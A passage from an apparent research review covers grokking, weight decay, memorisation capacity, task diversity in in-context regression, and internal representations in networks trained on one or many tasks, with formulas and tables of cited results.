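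Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. Networks then grokked modular addition and two other standard tasks without weight decay, while their weights grew substantially. When the researchers instead removed the part of each update that only scaled up the scores, the networks generalised without the long delay.

They also removed the delay by changing how they wrote the numbers. They replaced the 113 separate symbols with random strings of 14 binary digits, one for each number, which made the examples harder to tell apart and therefore harder to memorise. Training and test accuracy then rose together. The sums and the rule hadn't changed, so modular addition doesn't by itself cause grokking.

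Other work suggests that the total size of the weights matters less than researchers first assumed. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) shows that other penalties produce grokking too. With a penalty on the weights' absolute values, the sum of the squared weights rose while the network generalised. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes grokking to the effective learning rate, which is the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. Weight decay raises this rate by shrinking the weights, but a larger learning rate can also raise it.

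*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) proposes a rival explanation, in which a network first fits its training data with the features its random starting weights happen to provide ("lazy" learning) and only later develops features suited to the task ("rich" learning). Large starting weights prolong the lazy stage, and weight decay may help end it but isn't always necessary. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) also describes a fast stage followed by a slow one. It acknowledges that grokking can happen without weight decay when the task is to choose a category but, as far as its authors know, not when the task is to predict a quantity.

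The strength of weight decay also matters. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tested eight strengths on a task modulo 97, with ten runs each. No run grokked at 0.001 or 0.01. Every run did from 0.1 to 1.0, and the average time fell to about a sixth over that range. Only three runs grokked at 2.0, and none did at 5.0.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, give a model simple enough to show why too much weight decay can be harmful. One input always indicates the right category, but faintly. Hundreds of others are noise. The network quickly finds combinations of noise that happen to fit the training examples, and only slowly learns to use the faint signal. The contribution of that signal to the network's output (1 would be ideal) settles at

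θ = 1 − λ/(εq), or at 0 if this is negative

where λ is the strength of the weight decay, ε is the strength of the signal, and q is the share of the variation in the training labels that the noise cannot account for. With no weight decay, θ reaches 1, so the network can still grok. But using a faint signal takes large weights. In one experiment, with ε = 0.01 and 360 noise inputs for 400 examples, q was about 0.1. A weight decay of 0.001 was then enough to bring θ down to 0, and the network never learned to generalise. If there are more noise inputs than examples, the noise can explain every label, q is 0, and the network ends up guessing. Here too, then, there is an amount of data below which the general solution loses.

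The model is also at least a partial counterexample to the claim about weight decay and predicted quantities. It uses squared error, which is standard for predicting quantities, though its labels are categories.

Grokking therefore doesn't require weight decay. A moderate amount can make it faster and more reliable, but too much can stop a network from generalising at all.

### How much a network can store

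In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a transformer can memorise when there is no rule to find. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million weights on sequences of 64 tokens (the units in which a language model handles text), with each token picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each pick carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to write out the sequences using the model's predictions. The total reduction from 704 bits per sequence is the amount the model has stored.

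As the dataset grew, the stored amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights could hold about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 of the random sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average maximum only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight. These figures are lower bounds, since a model might store more with a better training method.

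Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text, where general knowledge of language helps a model predict passages it hasn't stored. To isolate what a model had stored about particular passages, they discounted whatever a reference model trained on much more text could also predict. Loss on new text rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. One explanation they offer is that a model without room for each passage has to share information between passages, and so learns patterns that also apply to new ones. They call this grokking too, but they compared models trained on different amounts of data, whereas Power and colleagues followed one network over time.

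The figure of 3.6 bits depends on the set-up. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per weight when each fact appears 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appears 100 times. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports 0.5 to 1 bit. Like Morris and colleagues, it also finds that capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights.

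However, a lack of space can't be the only reason networks find rules. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained transformers of many sizes on half of a modular division table. Their models could store about 0.785 bits per weight, so a model needs about 55,000 weights to store the training answers for division modulo 113. Many larger models still generalised without delay, even though they had enough space to memorise those answers first.

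Song and Ye explain this by speed. They timed how long each model took to memorise an equal amount of random data, and found that the number of passes through the data was roughly

12 · e^(11.1f)

where f is the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill. Data that would half fill a model takes about 3,100 passes to memorise, and data that would fill a tenth of it takes about 37. Larger models also learned the division rule faster, but the improvement was smaller. Grokking began at roughly the size where memorising became the quicker of the two. The match isn't exact, and the time they recorded for learning the rule may include some memorising. But their formulas also implied that for primes above about 168, no model of any size would grok consistently, and this held when they tested 197 and 199.

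### Similar transitions in language models

Evidence from outside arithmetic is weaker. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced grokking with images, film reviews and molecules, but only in an unusual set-up, and the effect was less dramatic. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a transformer with 10.6 million weights trained on simple arithmetic for 1.5 million steps. It reached about 98% on sums like those in its training data but stayed at 0% on a withheld combination of 5 and 7.

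During pretraining, a language model learns to predict a huge body of text. Unlike the networks in these experiments, it sees most of its training data only once, and it has far too little room to store it all. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed generalisation in ten saved versions of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. They counted a passage as memorised once the model's loss on it fell and stayed low. They measured generalisation with questions on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist subjects, after briefly training the model to follow instructions. When they paired groups of training passages with similar test questions, performance on the questions rose well after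 the loss on the passages had levelled off. They found no single moment when the whole model switched from memorising to generalising.

OLMoE sends each input through a few of its many subnetworks. Li and colleagues found that the routes for different passages became more alike after the model had "memorised" them, which suggests that it was processing them more generally. Their measure of memorisation is weak, because a low loss on a passage doesn't show that the model has stored it. They acknowledge that the model can predict passages it hasn't yet seen by combining what it learned from others. The delay might only mean that the test questions are harder than predicting the next word.

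*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) traces a delay in learning grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. Varma and colleagues give a reason not to expect a change as sharp as the one seen with arithmetic tables. With those tables, a network can only memorise answers, which is quick, or learn the rule, which is slow, whereas predicting text draws on spelling, grammar, arithmetic and many other skills, each learned at its own speed.

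The arithmetic experiments are therefore the better comparison for learners whose tasks change. In them, limited capacity, a penalty on large weights and enough data can favour a rule even though the task stays the same. A general solution that appears when tasks vary is not by itself evidence that the variation produced it, because adding tasks often also adds data. A fair test compares the learner with one of the same size trained on the same amount of data from fewer tasks.

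## Regression with a growing number of training tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) changed the number of training tasks while keeping the amount of data the same. In their main comparison, every transformer trained on 128 million sequences, which works out to 2 million per task with a pool of 64 tasks and about 3,900 per task with 32,768.

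Each task is a linear rule that multiplies each of eight input numbers by its own coefficient and adds the results. Each sequence contains 16 input-output pairs that follow the same rule, with some noise in the outputs. The network has to predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs.

Before training, the researchers drew a pool of M rules, with random coefficients from a bell curve centred on zero. Each training sequence used a rule from the pool but had new inputs and noise. They then tested the network on pool rules and on newly drawn ones. The network's weights stayed the same during a test, so it could handle a new rule only by in-context learning.

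### Two reference solutions

Regression is convenient here because the best possible predictor is known both for pool rules and for new ones.

For pool rules, it is a *memorising estimator* that keeps a list of all M rules. It gives each stored rule wᵢ a weight pᵢ that depends on Eᵢ, the sum of the squared errors that the rule would have made on the examples so far. It then predicts with the weighted average of the stored rules:

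ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and the weights pᵢ sum to one.

For new rules, the best predictor is *ridge regression*. It assumes no pool, only that coefficients come from the bell curve. It fits the examples directly but pulls the coefficients slightly towards zero to allow for noise:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X holds the inputs seen so far, y holds their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. With a single input number, this is just Σxy / (Σx² + σ²).

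Suppose there is one input number, the pool contains only y = x and y = −x, and σ² is 0.25, as in the experiment. A sequence follows a new rule, y = 0.5x, and its first two examples have no noise: an input of 1 gives 0.5, and an input of 2 gives 1. The squared errors sum to 1.25 for y = x and 11.25 for y = −x, so the memorising estimator puts almost all its weight on y = x and predicts 3 for an input of 3. Ridge regression estimates the coefficient as 2.5 / 5.25 = 0.476 and predicts 1.43, close to the correct 1.5. More examples would bring the ridge prediction closer to 1.5 but leave the memorising estimator's prediction at 3.

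The memorising estimator does better if the sequence follows y = x, which is in the pool. Given the examples (1, 1) and (2, 2), it predicts exactly 3 for an input of 3, while ridge regression predicts 2.86.

### Where the behaviour changed

The main results come from a base model with eight layers and inputs of eight numbers. With up to about 2⁶ (64) training tasks, it did as well as the memorising estimator on pool rules and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its behaviour began to differ from that of the memorising estimator, and it did much better than that estimator on new rules.

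Raventós and colleagues also tested the network on rules that lay between two rules from the training pool. When trained on 2⁵ tasks, the network did no better on these than the memorising estimator. With 2¹⁰ tasks, it did better than that estimator but worse than ridge regression. With 2¹⁵ tasks, it matched ridge regression even on rules halfway between two training rules.

They define the *task-diversity threshold* by how the network changes when it gets more sequences from the same pool of tasks, not by where its behaviour starts to change. Below the threshold, extra data makes the network more like the memorising estimator, and above it, more like ridge regression. For the base model, the threshold was between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), whether the extra data came from larger batches or more training steps.

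A small model with four layers, also with inputs of eight numbers, had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. The researchers used it to check whether networks trained on large pools of tasks had not trained long enough to memorise them. They trained it for up to 2 million steps, four times as long as before, and the threshold stayed in the same place. With more than about 2^11.5 (2,900) tasks, its learning curves looked like those of a network trained on unlimited tasks, and it kept getting closer to ridge regression throughout training.

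Memorising the training tasks does not explain these results, although a memoriser can pass tests on new tasks if the pool is dense enough. The pool that the memorising estimator would need grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. In a larger model with 12 layers, the threshold only doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for inputs of 8 numbers to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32.

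### Why fit alone would favour memorising

Above the threshold, networks settled on a solution with a higher training loss than the best available, so something besides fit must influence which solution training reaches. The training loss depends only on performance on pool rules, and the memorising estimator has the lowest possible expected loss on those. If training only reduced this loss and could reach any solution, the network would become the memorising estimator whatever the size of the pool, and more data per task should only make this more likely.

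Limited capacity is one possible explanation. The base model has about 1.6 million weights, so it could store about 5.7 million bits at the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured for random text. A pool of 2¹⁴ rules has 131,072 coefficients, which leaves 43 bits for each, more than enough. But the memorising estimator also has to compare every stored rule with the examples, and the network has only eight layers in which to do this.

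The experiments suggest that capacity matters up to a point. Making the small model wider or deeper raised its threshold, so it memorised larger pools, but making the base model wider had no effect.

Alternatively, the network might store only an approximate version of the pool. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each rule in the memorising estimator with a cloud of similar rules, choosing the cloud size that gave the best results on new rules. The network still did better than this estimator, so approximate memory of the pool doesn't explain its performance.

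Regularisation has a clearer effect. Weight decay, which can also speed up grokking, consistently lowered the threshold as the researchers increased its strength over three orders of magnitude, though the networks' predictions became less accurate. The main experiments didn't rely on weight decay, so the researchers suggest that ordinary training has some implicit bias with a similar effect.

### Trading loss against complexity

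Wurgaft and colleagues propose that the missing factor is a bias towards simple solutions. They use their log-odds of memorising, which weigh lower loss against greater complexity, to mix the two reference predictions:

prediction = p · (memorising prediction) + (1 − p) · (generalising prediction)

where p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). When the log-odds are 0, the two predictors have equal weight. When they are 2, the memorising one has 88% of the weight.

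They tested this account on the urns of coloured balls, linear regression, and a classification task. In the classification task, each sequence showed several labelled items, followed by a noisy version of one of them without its label. A memorising predictor ignores the sequence and recalls the label from training, while a generalising predictor copies the label of the most similar item in the sequence, which also works for items that were not in the training data.

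They fitted just three constants for each of 72 combinations of setting, network width, sequence length and task dimension, with 11 training runs per combination. The formula predicted the networks' outputs very well, including for pool sizes and training times left out of the fitting. The average R² was 0.97 in regression, and in classification the formula's predictions agreed with the networks' 92% of the time on average.

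These results are good evidence that the two reference predictors describe most of what the networks do, but weaker evidence about what causes the change from one to the other. The size of a compressed file may be a poor guide to how hard a solution is for a transformer to implement. In three of the classification conditions, the measure failed to explain why networks memorised small pools, so the researchers had to multiply the size of the generalising predictor's code by five. They also fitted the formula only to sequences from training tasks, so its accuracy on new tasks is untested.

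Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because it isn't the best response to the pool of training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it can be the best response for a learner that starts with a preference for simple predictors. This disagreement is about terminology, since both descriptions fit the same behaviour. Where the preference comes from matters more, and neither paper settles that.

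### In-context learning that fades

In the urn networks that drifted from the counting rule to the table, in-context learning appeared and then faded. Singh and colleagues reported such fading in 2023, in *The transient nature of emergent in-context learning in transformers*. Their 2025 follow-up, *Strategy coopetition explains the emergence and transience of in-context learning*, attributes the appearance and the fading to a mix of competition and cooperation between strategies.

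Wurgaft and colleagues also found fading in regression and classification. With small pools of training tasks, the networks memorised straight away. With medium-sized pools, performance on new tasks improved early in training and later got worse. With large pools, performance on new tasks often stayed good until training ended. In classification, fading appeared at only one or two pool sizes.

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the time when memorising takes over:

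N* = (ΔK / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

ΔK is the difference in complexity, ΔL is the difference in loss, and γ and α are fitted constants. Suppose α is 0.5 and doubling the number of training tasks doubles ΔK and cuts ΔL by a quarter. ΔK/ΔL then grows 2.7 times, and the takeover takes about seven times as long. In the urns setting, the takeover time grew faster than the number of tasks, as the formula predicts.

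The small regression model of Raventós and colleagues also became less general with longer training when its pool of tasks was below the threshold. It first got closer to ridge regression, then moved towards the memorising estimator. For pools of up to about 2¹⁰ tasks, the step at which it was closest to ridge regression grew roughly as M^0.47, so quadrupling the pool size M about doubled the time. This growth is slower than in the urns setting, but it measures when the network starts to move away from ridge regression, not when memorising takes over.

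The two groups disagree about whether generalisation lasts above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that the network kept getting closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues say this is misleading because the network was also getting closer to the memorising estimator. Their regression networks with 256 and 512 tasks approached the memorising estimator faster than they approached ridge regression. They expect the network to eventually start moving away from ridge regression, though perhaps only after very long training.

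This objection shows that getting closer to ridge regression doesn't rule out a later return to memorising, but not that the return happens. The runs lasted 100,000 steps, and the pools were far smaller than the thresholds Raventós and colleagues measured, though the networks also differed. For very large pools, the formula allows for no return.

Fading also depends on details of training. With a constant step size, the networks of Wurgaft and colleagues often levelled off before they fully matched the memorising predictor. Gradually reducing the step size brought them closer to it, but the effect was fragile. In one regression experiment, it appeared when the step size rose over the first 500 steps of training, but not when it rose over the first 5,000. A formula that includes only the number of tasks and the length of training can't account for this.

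### An exact theory for linear attention

Full transformers are too complicated for an exact theory. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) analyse a much simpler network in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*. Its single layer of *linear attention* combines pairs of inputs as a transformer does, but leaves out the normalisation and the layers that follow. After some further simplification, its prediction is a weighted sum of quantities computed from the sequence, so the best weights can be calculated directly. Some steps in the derivation are not rigorous, but simulations agree with the results.

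When each input has d numbers, the network needs about d examples in each sequence to estimate d coefficients. It has about d² weights, so it needs about d² training sequences. Lu and colleagues find that the number of training tasks must also grow in proportion to d.

They measure generalisation by the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. A learner that relies only on the examples in front of it would have no gap. Let κ be the number of training tasks divided by d. When sequences are long, training data is plentiful and there is no noise,

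gap = 1 − κ if κ is below 1, and 0 if κ is above 1

Always predicting zero gives an error of 1 on this scale. For inputs of 100 numbers, the gap is 0.4 with 60 training tasks, 0.1 with 90, and zero with 100.

Geometrically, each task can be read as a direction in a d-dimensional space. When d = 100, sixty tasks can cover at most 60 dimensions, so training does not reward the network for using the other 40. Once the tasks cover the whole space, a network that has learned to use every direction can handle any combination of them. The change is less sharp with shorter sequences and less data, and for large task pools the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/κ. The memorising estimator's gap shrinks far more slowly, because it needs a stored rule close to the new one.

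In both the theory and the regression experiments, the number of tasks needed to generalise grows in proportion to the dimension, but the theory doesn't predict the constant of proportionality seen in the experiments. The base model of Raventós and colleagues had its threshold at about 2,000 times the dimension, whereas the simplified network changes at one times the dimension. One likely reason is that linear attention can't carry out the memorising estimator's exponential weighting. When it "memorises", it specialises in the directions that its training tasks cover instead of storing the individual rules. A full transformer can come much closer to storing them, so it needs many more tasks to generalise.

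### Which tasks, as well as how many

So far, the new tasks have come from the same bell curve as the training tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extends the linear theory to cases where the new tasks and the training tasks come from different distributions. In this version, some directions matter more than others, and the ones that matter most may differ between training and test.

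Suppose most training rules depend heavily on the first input number and hardly at all on the eighth. A network that has learned this tends to treat an apparent effect of the eighth number as noise. That makes the network more accurate on similar rules but less accurate on a new rule that depends mainly on the eighth number.

In the theory, part of the error on new tasks depends on how well the two sets of directions match. More training tasks reduce the error when the match is good. They can increase it when the match is poor, probably because the network learns more precisely which directions it can ignore.

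Letey and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer and tested it on many distributions of tasks. Their measure of mismatch had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the test errors. A simpler measure that ignores the number of training tasks and the length of the sequences reached 0.96. The experiment therefore strongly supports the claim that the match matters, but gives less evidence on whether the full formula is needed.

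Training sometimes works better when its tasks differ from the ones that will come up later. When there were few training tasks, the theoretical error was lower if they concentrated more heavily on the most important directions than the test tasks did. Learning a few directions well then helped more than learning all of them badly. The advantage shrank as the number of training tasks grew, and too much concentration increased the error.

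### Fixed and learned features

The network's design also affects how much it gains from each task. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) studies tasks whose output is a curved function of one weighted sum of the inputs. The tasks share the same curve but have different weights.

They compare two simple networks with the same kind of attention. A *kernel learner* turns each input into a large fixed set of features, including products of pairs of input numbers, and then applies attention. A *feature learner* applies attention to the original inputs and then learns a curve that turns the result into a prediction. In their main experiment, each input had 32 numbers, the kernel learner used 559 features, and the pool had only 24 tasks. Always predicting the average output would give an error of 1.

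| Learner | Training sequences | Error on pool tasks | Error on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature | 36,864 | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| Kernel | 36,864 | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| Feature | 1,200,000 | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| Kernel | 1,200,000 | 0.037 | 0.657 |

With more data, the kernel learner overtook the other network on the training tasks but still did far worse on new ones. Anyone comparing the two only on the training tasks would therefore have picked the wrong network for transfer.

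The dimensions help explain this. The 24 tasks can cover at most 24 directions, out of 32 for the feature learner and 559 for the kernel learner, so the same pool is much less diverse for the kernel learner. With larger pools, the kernel learner also lost its advantage on pool tasks.

The feature learner also needs fewer examples in each sequence. To learn the curved part of these rules, it needs a number of examples proportional to d, while the kernel learner needs a number proportional to d². But the feature learner's curve is adjusted to the length of its training sequences, so it can do worse when test sequences are much shorter or even much longer, whereas longer test sequences always help the kernel learner.

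Gu and colleagues don't claim that the difference carries over to deeper transformers. Both of their networks have one layer of linear attention, and the feature learner's attention and curve are trained in separate stages.

### From regression to language models

These experiments show that a network can learn a general procedure from a finite pool of tasks, even when memorising those tasks would fit them better. They also show that more data from too few tasks can make a network worse at new ones. Both effects could occur in large language models, which also learn in context. The thresholds can't be applied to those models, because even within regression they depended on network size, the number of coefficients and the strength of weight decay.

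Applying the idea of a threshold to language would also require a way to count tasks. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks or measure their diversity. One passage may involve grammar, arithmetic and historical facts.

The range of possible strategies is probably wider too. Wurgaft and colleagues needed only two predictors to describe most of their networks' behaviour, but they cite earlier work on a slightly richer prediction task that identified four. Their account of why in-context learning fades also depends on networks training on the same tasks repeatedly. A language model trains on most passages only once, although similar tasks recur in different passages, so it is unclear whether its in-context learning should fade.

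The new regression tasks also come from the same family as the training tasks. They have new coefficients but are still linear rules, so success on them is weak evidence that a language model could handle a kind of request that its training text doesn't contain.

Collections of written instructions with example answers are closer to a countable pool of tasks than ordinary text is, so researchers could vary the number of tasks while keeping the amount of data fixed. But as Raventós and colleagues point out, these collections are expensive to produce and so cover only a few domains.

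## Internal representations after training on one task or many

In the regression experiments, networks trained on more tasks did better on new ones. But networks with very different internal activity can produce the same outputs, so these results don't show how the networks encoded their inputs. To find out whether training on more tasks also changes the representation, researchers have trained networks on one or several tasks about the same things, such as integers, cities or remembered directions, and compared their internal activity.

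### Integers and permutations

Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, trained small networks on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks. One collection of tasks used integers and included adding two numbers, finding the next number up (the *successor*) and finding the greatest common divisor. The other used permutations, which are orderings of the numbers from 1 to n. Its tasks included counting how many times a smaller number immediately follows a larger one, and how many numbers stand in their own place. For the ordering 3, 1, 4, 2, these counts are two and zero.

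After training, Meng and colleagues froze the networks and fitted linear probes to predict properties that were not among the training tasks. They scored the probes by R², where 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For integers, the transformer's score rose steadily from 0.200 after one task to 0.371 after 16. For permutations, it rose from 0.207 after one task to 0.308 after eight, then fell slightly to 0.301 after 16.

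An untrained network scored 0.215 on the permutations. So training on a single property made the other properties no easier to read than they were with random weights, and training on 16 raised the score by less than 0.09. Task diversity had a small effect, which also depended on the network's design. A simpler network without attention layers showed no such trend on the integers, and Meng and colleagues don't know why.

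They then tested whether the networks could use what they had learned. They trained each network a little further (*fine-tuning*) on 20 examples of a new integer task, predecessor, which asks for the number before a given one.

| Training before the 20 examples | Accuracy on predecessor |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0% |
| 4 tasks | 0.3% |
| 8 tasks, including successor | 72% |
| The same tasks without successor | 17% |
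| 16 tasks, including successor | 21% |
| 16 tasks, with twice as much training | 36% |

Most of the jump between four and eight tasks seems to come from one closely related task, successor, rather than from the number of tasks. A lack of practice can't explain the fall to 17% when successor is removed, because the seven remaining tasks each get slightly more practice. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, because there were only three runs of each kind and results varied by more than ten percentage points both with all eight tasks and without successor.

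The network trained on 16 tasks scored lower, but it also had less practice on each task. Every network in the main comparison trained on 1.28 million examples. Divided equally, that is 160,000 per task with eight tasks and 80,000 with 16. The 16-task network learned some tasks much less well, with 35% accuracy on addition compared with 86% for the eight-task network. Doubling its training gave it as much practice per task as the eight-task network, but its accuracy on predecessor reached only 36%, so the difference in practice explains at most part of the gap.

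Any experiment that adds tasks must either give each task less practice or increase the total amount of training. The regression experiments had the same trade-off, but it mattered less there because every task was a linear rule, so practice on one was also practice in the method that solved the rest.

Transfer to other integer tasks was poor. With 20 examples, the eight-task network got 8% right on modular addition, under 1% on least common multiples and 0% on sorting lists. The networks had mostly trained on numbers of up to five digits. On numbers of seven to ten digits, they got no successors, sums, differences or products right, so whatever helped with predecessor was not a counting rule that works at any length.

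For permutations, accuracy on new properties after 20 examples rose from 17% with one training task to 34% with 16, but an untrained network also reached 34%. Meng and colleagues had fine-tuned the untrained network with a learning rate 30 times higher than the trained network's. The trained network led by 12 percentage points when both used the lower rate and by 3 when both used the higher one. The better probe scores therefore came with some advantage in learning new tasks, but most of it disappeared at the higher learning rate.

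### A map of cities

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, compared networks whose tasks all depended on the same hidden facts, the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. The training data contained code numbers for the cities and the answers to questions about them, but not the coordinates. The seven kinds of question included the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, and whether the line between one pair crosses the line between another.

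Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently depending on the task. Training on distances produced thread-like shapes, training on angles produced a sheet, and training on compass directions produced separate clumps. Linear probes could still recover the coordinates from most of these arrangements. The arrangements formed in roughly the first 15% of training and then hardly changed, although accuracy kept rising.

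Park compared networks using *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). CKA measures how well two networks agree on which pairs of cities produce similar activity, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), regardless of which units carry the information. Pairs of networks trained on two tasks each had much higher CKA than pairs trained on one task each, even when the two networks had no task in common. In the later layers, the average for networks with no shared tasks levelled off at about 0.85 with two or three tasks each. The single-task networks were about as accurate on their own tasks as the multi-task networks, so poorer learning doesn't explain their lower CKA.

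The permutation networks give some support to this. Meng and colleagues found an average CKA of 0.09 between networks trained on single properties with no direct mathematical relation. The average was 0.29 between networks trained on four properties each, with no related pairs across the two sets. They designed the second experiment for a different purpose, to test whether adding related pairs would raise CKA, and found that adding them did not raise it consistently.

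Park trained a network on all seven tasks. The network's activity, plotted along its main directions of variation, looked like a world map, so position accounted for much of the variation. This is better evidence than a probe provides, because the directions were calculated without using the coordinates. No network learned the crossing task when trained on it alone, but networks did learn it when it was paired with any other task. Park suggests that the easier task supplied a usable map.

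Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, collectively called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task network on questions about them, mixed with some of the original data. If the network used a single position for each city across all tasks, learning the new cities' positions from one kind of question should have helped it answer the others. Training on angles improved answers to every kind of question about Atlantis, but training on distances helped only with distances, even though distances to three known cities are usually enough to locate a point on a map.

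Combining tasks made this worse. Park expected a network fine-tuned on two tasks to do about as well on each question as the better of the two networks fine-tuned on only one of them. Networks did worse than this when one of the two tasks was distance. A probe fitted to the ordinary cities also misplaced Atlantis by nearly ten times as much when the fine-tuning included distances. A network that had trained on Atlantis from the start placed it as well as any other city, so its ocean location didn't cause the error.

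Park hypothesizes that fine-tuning on distances stores the new cities in parts of the network's activity that the other tasks don't use. Only one of the seven tasks behaved this way, but the result is a serious warning against inferring transfer from a tidy representation, because new learning could bypass the map that the old cities shared across all seven tasks. Park considers whether the representation is "fractured", a term from a 2025 critique by Kumar and colleagues for knowledge that a network holds in disconnected pieces.

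### Shared parts in recurrent networks

A *recurrent network* has an internal state that it updates at each moment, so it can use earlier inputs in later responses. Neuroscientists train such networks on tasks from experiments with animals. In one task, the network receives a direction as input, stores it through a delay, and then responds in the same direction. In an "anti" version, it responds in the opposite direction.

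When a single network learns 20 such tasks together, its units can form clusters that each serve a group of tasks. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, looked for the reason in how the network's state changes over time. They began with *fixed points*, which are states the network stays in once it reaches them. Their networks stored a direction using a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. The stimulus moved the state near the ring, and during the delay the state settled on the matching point. Driscoll and colleagues call this kind of reusable pattern a *dynamical motif*.

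A network trained on both the ordinary and the anti version used one ring for both. It handled the difference earlier, by sending the state to opposite sides of the ring for the same stimulus. To check that this was a single ring and not two similar ones, the researchers changed the task-identifying input from one task's value to the other's in 20 small steps. The ring moved smoothly and was present at every step. When they did the same with two tasks that had little in common, the relevant fixed point jumped. The researchers acknowledge that a different path between the two inputs might have revealed a connection.

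Motifs also recurred across tasks in networks trained on 15 tasks. Tasks that required memory of an exact direction shared a ring, while tasks that required memory of only a category shared a pair of fixed points. A few tasks were so different from the others that they had their own motifs. The pattern was similar across networks of different designs, although the exact layout of the fixed points varied.

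When Driscoll and colleagues silenced one cluster of units, only the tasks with a delayed response suffered, which is causal evidence that the cluster supported those tasks. Whether such clusters formed depended partly on the type of unit. In networks whose units could also take negative values, the same groupings of tasks existed but were spread across many units. A network can therefore divide its computation into reusable parts without forming obvious clusters.

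Limited space doesn't seem to explain why the networks share motifs. When Driscoll and colleagues trained networks nearly ten times as large, without noise, the motifs were still shared. These networks had room for separate solutions, but training didn't produce them, much as large networks learned modular division without first memorising it.

Driscoll and colleagues report that their networks reused existing motifs to learn new tasks quickly. In the earlier work with 20 tasks, the benefit of earlier training depended on which components the old tasks shared with the new one. A network learned a delayed anti task faster after practising delays and anti responses than after practising context-dependent decisions. The reverse was true for a new context-dependent decision task. The pattern is the same as with successor and predecessor, but it is easier to see what transfers here.

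*Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* studies representations that encode each underlying variable in the same way whatever the values of the others. These representations emerged even when only a fraction of the training tasks depended closely on those variables.

### Predicting orbits without learning forces

The orbit network of Vafa and colleagues predicted positions almost perfectly but transferred poorly to predicting forces. The theorems about agents with many goals don't rule this out, because the network was trained for only one goal, predicting the next position.

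Each training sequence gave positions in one simulated solar system at intervals of either a week or six months. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network predicted the next bin. The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the sun's.

To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues used the same kind of test as with Othello. They call it an *inductive bias probe* because it shows how a learner tends to generalise from a few examples. They made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, then fine-tuned the network on each and examined its answers for other inputs. If the network had organised its knowledge around those quantities, it should have given similar answers for similar states. Instead, its answers were often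 similar for very different states and different for very similar ones.

The search for the force law behind the network's predictions used 10,000 simulated solar systems. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search instead produced five formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out the distance and one of the masses.

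The force test was harder for the orbit network than for the comparison learner that recovered Newton's law. A light planet's path around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. The orbit network could therefore learn little about the planet's mass from positions, while the comparison learner was given the mass directly. This difference might explain errors in the overall strength of the force, but it doesn't explain a formula that ignores distance.

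Results from Othello suggest that such networks instead keep what they need to predict the next move, much as the weather note with only "buy" or "don't buy" keeps what one ticket price requires. Different boards can have the same set of legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to report the whole board, it often gave a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the right one. On new tasks, networks also treated boards with the same legal moves as more alike than other boards. Networks that scored better on the inductive bias probe also did better on new tasks about the board, such as judging which player had more pieces.

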